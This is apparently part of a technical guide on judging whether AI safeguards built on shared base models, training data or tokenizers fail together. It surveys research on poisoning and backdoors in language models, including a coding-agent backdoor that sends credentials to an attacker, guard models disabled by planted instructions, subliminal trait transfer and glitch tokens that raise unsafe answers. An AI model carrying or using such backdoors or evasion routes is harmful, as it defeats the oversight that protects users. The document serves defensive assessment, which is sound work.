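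The poisoned data was meant to give the model a harmless backdoor that would make it write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested for the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is very high for random characters. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

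With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, but with 100 it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. The backdoor's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

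This matters for safeguards because a filter is often much smaller than the assistant it protects, and its base model may have learned from far less text. If a larger training set diluted the effect of poisoned documents, a number large enough to affect the filter might be too small to affect the assistant. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the same few hundred documents could affect both.

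They found the same pattern with a different backdoor that made an existing open model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. The company's inventory also lists a public set of harmful requests. If two developers both fine-tuned on a poisoned copy of that set, they could not count on their other examples to dilute the poisoned ones.

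The figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Anthropic's own summary limits it to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and that writing gibberish is much simpler than a behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

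Many accidental faults have no trigger. Graf and colleagues' training experiments are closer to these faults, although the biased text was deliberate. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to a new statement when it favoured the promoted company than when the names were swapped. When 0.1% of the tokens came from such comments, the score rose by 17 to 21 points at every model size.

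The number of copies seems to matter here as well. At 0.01%, the 65-million-weight model was trained on about 260,000 tokens of biased comments, and its score rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a model eleven times larger was trained on about 280,000, and its score rose by 11.1 points. Other pairs in the results match less closely, so this only hints that a false claim repeated on enough pages could cause errors in a large model as well as a small one.

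Dilution does seem to help against general damage from junk text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a fraction ε of the tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a.

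If the model's error changed smoothly with the amount of poison, the exponent a would be 2. At the best weights for clean text, a small change in the weights does almost no harm. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information in text. Their mechanism gives exponents below 2, which would make small amounts of junk more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. Even so, the damage shrinks as the share of junk falls. An assessor should therefore worry less about scattered, unrelated scanning errors than about one error that many sites have copied.

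### Whether it survives later training

A fault in a base model matters to the company only if it remains in the finished safeguard. More training on clean text can weaken it. Souly and colleagues tested this in the language-switching model, not in the 72 models with the gibberish backdoor. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no general rule. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

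Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested that with larger doses in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They poisoned models of 604 million to 7 billion weights during pretraining and then put them through two stages of clean training. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, was followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows their results alongside those of two experiments from 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and the one by Graf and colleagues.

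| Experiment | Fault | Share of poisoned tokens | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% and above | Persists |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeats its private instructions after a trigger | 0.1% | Persists, more strongly in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Obeys harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | False facts and product preferences, no trigger | 0.1% | Persists |
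| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one company, no trigger | 0.1% | 2.6 of 19.0 points remain at 1.3 billion weights |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | Hidden behaviour in an AI agent, ordinary phrase as trigger | 0.1% | Persists at 1.7 and 4 billion weights |

The gibberish backdoor was also hard to notice, because without the trigger the finished models produced gibberish no more often than clean models did. With the trigger, up to 100% of their answers were gibberish. A safety classifier with this fault would return gibberish instead of a verdict on a triggered input, so it could fail open or closed.

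Obeying harmful requests, the fault most directly relevant to refusals, did not survive. That is encouraging, but the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their text incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training to learn to give coherent harmful answers. They trained the models on about 5% of the full dataset, so the result may not hold for a commercial model.

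The smallest dose that clearly persisted in this study was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or 1 million tokens. That is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies together don't show that 250 documents are enough to put a fault in a finished assistant. Zhang and colleagues also note that filters may catch gibberish more easily than plausible English. The gibberish backdoor, which researchers have measured most carefully, may therefore be one of the less likely to reach the training data.

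The 2026 studies differ on whether larger models are more likely to keep a fault through later training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors* hypothesises that larger models are better at carrying a rare trigger through later training. In its 4-billion-weight model, the strongest backdoor appeared at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of triggered tasks, and final reinforcement learning did not reduce this. If the attempts were independent, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure. A rare string of characters worked as a trigger for only 10% to 14% of tasks, and another way of writing the poisoned documents produced a much weaker backdoor. The two studies differ in the type of fault, the later training and the method of measurement, so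 neither is a good basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

*Agentic Backdoors* also shows that tests of a base model can miss a backdoor. The backdoor rarely showed straight after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger worked. It appeared only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format. The poisoned base models also scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at 4 billion weights). An assessor should therefore test the finished safeguard and not rely on a clean result for its base model.

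Text that nobody meant as an attack can also have lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that online discussion of AI in the pretraining data changes how a model behaves, and that the change persists through the training that makes it an assistant. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code generally did not change the level of misaligned behaviour. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that learned false facts during continued pretraining repeated them when the questions were reworded. The false facts also carried over between English and Russian, though less reliably. Running two safeguards in different languages would therefore give only partial protection against a shared falsehood.

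### The missing test across independent developers

All of these experiments poison models one at a time. The 72-model experiment comes closest to testing several models with a common fault, but one team trained all 72 with one recipe and put the poison directly into the data. Real developers use different tokenizers, filters and mixtures of sources, and they fine-tune for different purposes. No published experiment appears to follow one contaminated corpus into models from several independent developers and count how many acquire the fault. The last three factors in the formula therefore haven't been measured for two models from independent developers. Multiplying figures from different studies wouldn't give their values, because the figures describe different faults.

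Researchers could run such a test safely with harmless backdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include these in large training runs and check which ones survive. *Gaperon* (2025) did this in a family of open English-French models, using triggers that make the model change language. If several developers agreed to include the same backdoors, they could see how often their models acquire the same fault. This need not be too expensive, because one training run can serve several experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors in a single run alongside several unrelated experiments.

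Until someone runs that test, the company can narrow the question in a few ways:

- It can ask B's developer which Common Crawl releases and Wikipedia snapshots went into the training data. An error that first appeared after the latest of these can't have reached B through pretraining.
- It can ask how the developer filtered the text, and in particular whether the filters removed user comments and whether a model rewrote the pages.
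- It can test all three finished safeguards on errors that are already known to circulate in their field, such as nonsense terms, outdated rules and widely copied false claims. If the action checker accepts the same false claims as the other two, the company has found a shared weakness, whatever its source.

None of these steps would find a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. If B's developer confirms that it used the same crawl, the company should change the action checker's entry from "unknown" to "yes". The company still can't derive a beta factor from that entry, because nobody has measured how often two models trained separately on the same crawl develop the same fault.

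## Judging which faults a shared base model passes on

In the example, the input filter and the output classifier are both derived from base model A. They don't necessarily have every fault in A's published weights, because other developers trained those weights further along the way. How much of a fault remains depends on what that training changed.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

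Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which makes the model slightly better at the new examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common and cheaper method, doesn't move the parent's weights at all. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the developer freezes each of the parent's weight matrices, W₀, trains two thin matrices, U and V, and adds their product:

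W = W₀ + (α/r) × UV,

where the rank r is the number of columns in U, and α sets the size of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 has only about 66,000 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. The child is the whole parent plus that correction.

Neither method targets a fault that the developer doesn't know about. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for what one step of clean training does to a hidden behaviour. Let L be the model's loss on that behaviour, which is low when the model shows it reliably. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction in which moving the weights would raise L fastest, and let c be the same gradient for the loss on the clean examples. A step of size η moves the weights by −ηc, so

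new L ≈ old L − η (g · c).

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the behaviour doesn't change. If the product is negative, L rises and the behaviour fades. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the behaviour. Clean training therefore removes a hidden fault only as a side effect, and how much it removes depends on the developer's examples. The formula describes a single small step, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

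### Backdoors in the parent's weights

Zhan and colleagues measured that result in AI agents that repair software. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent ran a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker's server. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of successful, ordinary work, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for resolving the software issue.

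| Model size (weights) | Attack success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one input at most. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor but did not remove it completely. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on the repair, and the trigger never appeared in training, so nothing penalised the backdoor.

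The percentages also depend heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, whose training and test sets partly overlapped, supervised fine-tuning left attack success at 49% in the smallest model and 40% in the 7-billion-weight model. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the main 7-billion-weight result only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 updates on new examples lowered it to 2%. But the new examples were failed repair attempts, so their novelty may not explain the drop, and the researchers did not establish that the model remained as useful. A backdoor can also be built to survive clean training better, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

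An earlier study, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), found much less erosion. After heavily poisoned models were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90% on a test of customer-service tools and at 100% on a test of web browsing. The clean browsing examples came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, which should have made the poison's effect easier to remove. In a separate run on the customer-service test, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but lowered attack success only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

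The two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of clean training, and neither shows which of these differences explains the gap between 7% and 100%. An assessor who learns of a backdoor in A should therefore presume that both descendants have it until someone tests them with the trigger. Looking for an unknown backdoor in the weights is harder. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every malicious case but also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless browsing tasks, partly because the researchers had no ideal data for calibrating it.

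An inherited backdoor can also change form. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defence against backdoors with unknown triggers. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model, in the hope of displacing the first, and then trains the model to ignore the second trigger. The first step took hold in 100 of 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, with these effects on the original backdoor:

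- In 56 experiments, it disappeared.
- In 19, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the original action. Huang and colleagues call this rerouting, and in 8 of the 19 the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time.
- In 10, it partly survived.
- In 15, it persisted.

After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although one model's internal values still contained traces of the old trigger. Installing a second backdoor isn't ordinary fine-tuning, so these proportions don't carry over to a developer who trains only on clean examples. Rerouting still matters to an assessor testing for a shared fault, because one trigger might make the input filter approve a harmful message and the output classifier return nonsense. A test that looked for the same wrong output from both would miss their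 common cause.

Backdoors that work equally well at release can also differ in how well they survive later training. When Huang and colleagues had a different model write the poisoned examples for five persistent backdoors, all five still worked every time at first, but the next round of training erased four.

### Ordinary weaknesses and blind spots

Most faults in a base model have no trigger, and nobody planted them. For example, A might read Swahili badly or lose track of the beginning of a long document. The approximation above applies to these faults too. If a filter is trained only on short English messages, that training does little directly to change how the model reads long texts in Swahili, and any improvement is a side effect.

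In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) found that a parent's properties can affect its descendants even when the later developer has a different goal. Making a base model satisfy certain definitions of fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models fine-tuned from it, even when fairness was defined another way. They also define "dispersed control", a condition in which a later developer cannot reverse a change made further up the chain. This would apply to a filter's developer if, for instance, no affordable amount of fine-tuning could make up for text missing from A's pretraining.

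The software-agent study offers another hint. Its 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before it had a backdoor. Inserting the backdoor cut this to 20, and after both stages of clean training it was 14. The clean training may itself have held the score down, but it didn't restore what the model had lost.

Ordinary weaknesses are easier to look for than backdoors because nobody has to guess a secret trigger. The company can give the same difficult messages to A and to both safeguards, though A may need a few worked examples in its input before it can act as a filter. If both safeguards miss messages that A also misclassifies, but an unrelated model of similar quality handles them well, A is the likely source of the weakness.

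### Traits that pass between related models

A base model can also affect its descendants indirectly, by making them more likely to pick up traits from one another. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026.

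In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer with content other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but was never given the instruction about owls. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

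A harmful trait passed in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which also makes a model misbehave outside coding, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on that output gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems instead, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misbehaviour, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for the comparison students.

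Student models reliably picked up a teacher's favourite animal only when both had started from the same weights. The one apparent exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but other reports suggest that these two OpenAI models also share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later tested two open models, OLMo and Qwen, as each other's teachers with three animals and found no transfer in either direction.

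Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. The idea is easiest to see for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Both start from weights θ. The teacher takes one small step, T, that lowers some loss, such as a measure of how little it likes owls. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the outputs on input x change as the weights move away from θ. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J(x)T, and the student's first training step is

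S = k × Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)T,

where k is a positive number and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying by T gives

T · S = k × Σ |J(x)T|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, and this lowers the teacher's loss as well (unless the two steps happen to be exactly at right angles). If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, the squares no longer appear, and the guarantee is gone. The theorem covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

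Later work has shown that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in open Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. Where it did occur, it depended on the rank of the LoRA correction and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from its usual 8.9% to 50.4% when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. These results don't settle what happened in the OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues caution that favourite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism is unclear.

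*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors also transferred this way, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait can reach a student through the judge's scores alone. Checking only for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

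This makes it more important for the company's inventory to record which model wrote or labelled each safeguard's training data. If a descendant of A wrote the practice messages for the input filter, reading them for anything suspicious would not rule out this kind of transfer. A descendant of B would be safer in this respect, although it could still pass on visible mistakes, such as wrong labels, to any student.

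### Filters from the same family as the assistant

Operators can often find a ready-made filter with the same family name as their assistant. Qwen3Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Granite Guardian and AprielGuard share their names with general-purpose models from Alibaba, OpenAI, IBM and ServiceNow. The assessor still has to find the exact model each filter was built from. If the assistant was built from the same model, a single fault could make the assistant produce something harmful and the filter miss it.

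Boisvert and colleagues tested these four guards on records of agents' actions, some of them malicious. In half of the tests, the researchers had inserted the malicious action directly into the record. In the other half, an agent had obeyed hostile instructions planted in a web page or a tool's output, and the record included those instructions. The table shows the share of malicious cases that each guard caught.

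| Guard | Direct, browsing | Direct, customer service | Planted instructions, browsing | Planted instructions, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 4.3% | 69.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 20.8% |

This is not a test of common descent. A Qwen model had produced the customer-service records for the direct test, and Qwen3Guard caught none of the malicious ones, but neither did Granite Guardian. The more likely explanation is that sending data to an outside address looks like ordinary work to a guard that doesn't know the context. Even if no two guards had caught the same case, all four together would have stopped less than 12% of the direct browsing attacks. (GPT-OSS-Safeguard's higher figures for customer service mean little, because it also flagged about half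 of the harmless records.)

Reading the same attacker's text may be another coupling factor that makes an agent and its guard fail together. Detection by Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard fell to zero when planted instructions were present, and Boisvert and colleagues think the text that took over the agent also disabled these guards. The choice of guard can still matter a great deal, since AprielGuard scored 69.3% in the browsing test.

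The evidence that sharing a base model itself causes systems to miss the same things is indirect. It includes the inherited backdoors described above and the two closely related Llama models that nearly always gave the same wrong answers, though those two models are probably much more alike than an assistant and a heavily fine-tuned filter. A direct test would build two filters by fine-tuning the assistant's base model and an unrelated base model of similar quality on the same examples, then compare how often each filter missed harmful answers that the assistant actually gave. Comparing filters already on the market can't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in size, training data and definition of harm.

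If the provider in the example confirms that its hosted assistant descends from A, the company will know that the assistant shares a base model with both the input filter and the output classifier. It should then not treat the assistant's refusals as independent of either.

### From partial inheritance to a joint failure rate

Suppose that A has a backdoor and that fine-tuning has weakened it by different amounts in the two safeguards. For realistic numbers, we can use extra training runs by Zhan and colleagues, who started with a 7-billion-weight model whose backdoor still worked on 17 of 100 triggered inputs and trained two copies on different data. The backdoor then worked on 16 of the 100 inputs in the first copy and on 2 in the second. Both copies were coding agents, but suppose that the first is the input filter, the second is the output classifier, and each approves a harmful message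 when its backdoor works.

Let q be the share of harmful messages that contain the trigger. The backdoor makes both safeguards fail with probability

q × P(filter fails, given the trigger) × P(classifier fails, given the trigger and the filter's failure).

The first two factors are q and 0.16. The third depends on whether the same inputs trigger both backdoors, which Zhan and colleagues do not report.

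| Relation between the two sets of inputs | Both fail, given the trigger |
|---|---|
| No input in common | 0% |
| Independent (0.16 × 0.02) | 0.32% |
| One of the classifier's two inputs is among the filter's 16 | 1% |
| Both of the classifier's inputs are among the filter's 16 | 2% |

One of the last two rows would hold if the extra training only removed attack successes. Both sets would then lie within the parent's original 17 inputs. The filter's set would leave out one of the 17, so it would include at least one of the classifier's two. The joint rate would be 1% or 2%, three to six times the rate expected under independence. This inference is plausible but not proven, because attack success rose as well as fell during training. The count of 2 in 100 is also very uncertain.

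Two models derived from the same base may also respond to different inputs. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input after a model's own formatting, so the same message might be long enough to trigger the backdoor in the filter but not in the classifier.

Ignoring the trigger leads to a much larger error. If 1 harmful message in 10,000 contains it, the backdoor adds 0.000016 to the filter's overall failure rate and 0.000002 to the classifier's. Multiplying these gives a joint failure rate of about 3 in 100 billion. But the same trigger activates both backdoors, so even the "independent" row of the table gives 0.0001 × 0.0032, or about 3 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times higher. With both inputs in common, the joint rate is 2 in a million.

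An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message, which sets q to 1 and raises the joint failure rate to the figure in the table.

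## Checking shared tokenizers and text preparation

The input filter and the output classifier inherited A's tokenizer along with its weights. The company's table has a "no" in that row for the action checker because it descends from B. The company should still check that entry, since developers who train a model from scratch often reuse the tokenizer from someone else's model. A fault in the tokenizer, or in the code that prepares text for it, can therefore affect models that share no weights.

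### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. The developer's software cuts a sample of text into single characters or bytes and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. The most frequent pair becomes a new unit, or token. The software then counts again with the new token in place, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Suppose the sample contains "hat" 5 times, "that" 4 times and "the" 6 times:

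| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 10 | h·a·t, th·a·t, th·e |
| 2 | a + t | 9 | h·at, th·at, th·e |
| 3 | th + e | 6 | h·at, th·at, the |
| 4 | h + at | 5 | hat, th·at, the |
| 5 | th + at | 4 | hat, that, the |

A splitting pattern first separates the words, numbers and punctuation in a new text, and no token can cross these boundaries. The tokenizer then applies the merges it learned in training, in the same order, so "heat" becomes h·e·at.

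The developer has to set the vocabulary before training, because the model stores the values it learns for each token, called the token's embedding, in a numbered row. If someone swapped the tokenizer afterwards, row 1,784, for example, would stand for a different piece of text. Developers of derivative models sometimes add tokens for another language but keep the existing ones.

### Tokens without a learned meaning

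In the example, "th" and "at" stay in the vocabulary even though every word in the sample now has its own token. In real text, both would soon appear in other words, but a fragment of a username that is repeated throughout one website might not. If the developer then trains the model on text that excludes that website, the fragment's token will hardly appear in training.

In most models, a training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its embedding keeps its random starting values, or a routine step in training shrinks them towards zero. Either way, the model doesn't learn what the token means. Fine-tuning works the same way, so a derivative model usually has the same gap unless its developer's fine-tuning examples contain the token.

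Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered such tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. While sorting tokens into clusters, they noticed some strange ones near the centre of the whole set of 50,257 (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*). All GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared this set, and inputs containing the strange tokens made the models behave erratically. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

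Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search into a routine for open models with BPE tokenizers:

1. They turn each token into text and run that text through the tokenizer again. If a different result comes back, ordinary text can't produce the token, and they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character.
2. They rank the rest by how little training their embeddings show. If the model has separate embeddings for input and output, they use the length of the input embedding, because unused ones are usually short. If one set serves both purposes, they average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused. They then calculate 1 − (e · u) ÷ (|e| |u|), where u is that average and e is the token's embedding. A result near zero means that e points the same way as the unused ones.
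3. They prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% most suspicious tokens. If the model never gives a token a probability of 1% or more, they count it as under-trained.

Testing only the top 2% of tokens, as in step 3, misses few of the under-trained ones. In the open model OLMo, this shortcut found 175, while a test of all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191.

"Fishing for Magikarp" reports under-trained tokens in all 24 models it lists, usually 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of the models that share all or part of a tokenizer.

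| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 0.35% |
| cl100k, slightly modified | StableLM2 12B | 138 | 0.14% |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 1.62% |

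Models with a borrowed tokenizer tend to have more under-trained tokens, because their training text differs more from the text used to build the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model, and the model has one of the lowest counts of under-trained tokens. Models that share a tokenizer can also differ in which tokens are under-trained. For example, "SolidGoldMagikarp" met the threshold for an under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

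Even so, some faults appear in models from several companies. OpenAI made the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of its tokens, "ForCanBeConverted", is under-trained in models from Alibaba, Stability AI and Meta. Land and Bartolo also tested OpenAI's own models on a list of suspect tokens that includes this one, and every one they tested that was older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens. The companies did not need to share weights or training data for this to happen.

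Newer models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models from six tokenizer families, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one test. A single wrong answer was enough to fail, so these rates don't mean that models have become much worse since 2024. For Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens failed at least one test and 11,733 failed repetition. Land and Bartolo's stricter method flagged 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

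Tang and colleagues also tested how these tokens affect models' output. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the name was written "fortawesome", which is a single faulty token. In five models, 70.7% of the sampled tokens caused an error in at least one of three tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text and completing code. When the researchers inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. Replacing those tokens with equivalent sequences of normal ones reduced the figure to 6.1%.

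These tokens are rare in ordinary text, so they add little to a safeguard's average miss rate. They matter more to a company whose product names, database fields or code contain them.

### Faults in the code around the tokenizer

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software adds markers to show where the text starts, who wrote each message and where it ends. The pattern for adding them is called the chat template, and every stage of training after pretraining relies on it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Templates can differ only in the spaces around their markers, as do successive versions listed in Mistral AI's *Tokenization*.

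A wrong template usually causes no error message, and its effect is hard to predict. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models can cope with text cut in unusual ways if their training clearly separated the question from the answer. In the same paper, fine-tuning a model without any template lowered its score on a spelling test from 0.786 to 0.0698. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), however, applying the official template lowered accuracy on maths questions for all six models tested. An assessor should therefore test a safeguard with the exact template it uses in service.

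The splitting pattern can be wrong too. Mistral AI published the Mistral Small 3.1 model with one tokenizer file for its own software and another, which had the wrong splitting pattern, for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* gives the example of the word "The" in single quotation marks, which should become three tokens (the opening mark, the word and the closing mark). The faulty file produced four, splitting "The" into "T" and "he", because its pattern treated the opening mark and the T as the end of a contraction, like the 't in "don't".

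Mistral AI found that the mistake affected less than 1% of tokens. But any derivatives of this model that were trained with Transformers before the fix were trained on wrongly cut text. Mistral AI expects the effect to fade with fine-tuning, though training may take longer and the result may be worse. The fix also creates a new problem for derivatives that have adapted to the wrong cuts, since they may now receive text cut differently from their training examples. The warning that came with the fix is unreliable too, and one user complained of seeing it constantly with a Llama 3 tokenizer.

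An inference engine can spread this kind of fault across unrelated model families. In April 2024, the developers of the engine llama.cpp reworked its text splitting in *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, which also added patterns or tests for Falcon, Phi-3, MPT and StarCoder. Model files then needed a label to identify the right splitting pattern. Older files had no label, so the engine used a default pattern and displayed a warning that output quality would suffer. Users reported the warning for Cohere's Command R, in *Missing pre-tokenizer type, model should be regenerated*, and for Llama 3, in *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*. To fix the problem, someone had to regenerate each model file as well as update the engine.

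Different engines can also have the same fault. Llama 3's chat template adds a start marker, and by default its tokenizer adds another. Developers of the llama.cpp, vLLM and InfiniLM engines all had to deal with doubled start markers. In InfiniLM, the extra marker shifted the rest of the text by one position, and the model gave an entirely different answer than it did in Transformers. Adding a second marker in Transformers reproduced InfiniLM's answer, which confirmed the cause. Running two safeguards on different engines would not have protected them from this fault. irvingjr points out in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* that the same doubling can happen in training. A safeguard might therefore learn from text with two markers and then receive only one in service.

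Characters that look alike also cause differences. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows "é" to be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. It also has many kinds of space. Some software converts these variants to a single form and some doesn't. In *tokenizer : BPE fixes*, llama.cpp's developers corrected its handling of Unicode spaces for two DeepSeek models. They also found that two versions of Gemma's tokenizer split long runs of spaces differently.

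Software can also change a model's output when converting tokens back into text. Before a fix to Transformers, an old clean-up step could delete the spaces before full stops and exclamation marks. An output classifier might then judge a slightly different text from the one the assistant wrote.

Two classifiers that cut text in the same way can share a weakness, even if different developers trained them.

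### Checks on the company's safeguards

The company can start by comparing the tokenizer files. Two files with different hashes may still be nearly the same, so it should also count how many tokens the vocabularies share. For example, about 100,000 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens come from cl100k. The splitting pattern, the chat template and the handling of Unicode each need their own row in the inventory, because two tokenizers can have the same vocabulary and differ in any of these. If B's vocabulary extends A's, the action checker's "no" is wrong.

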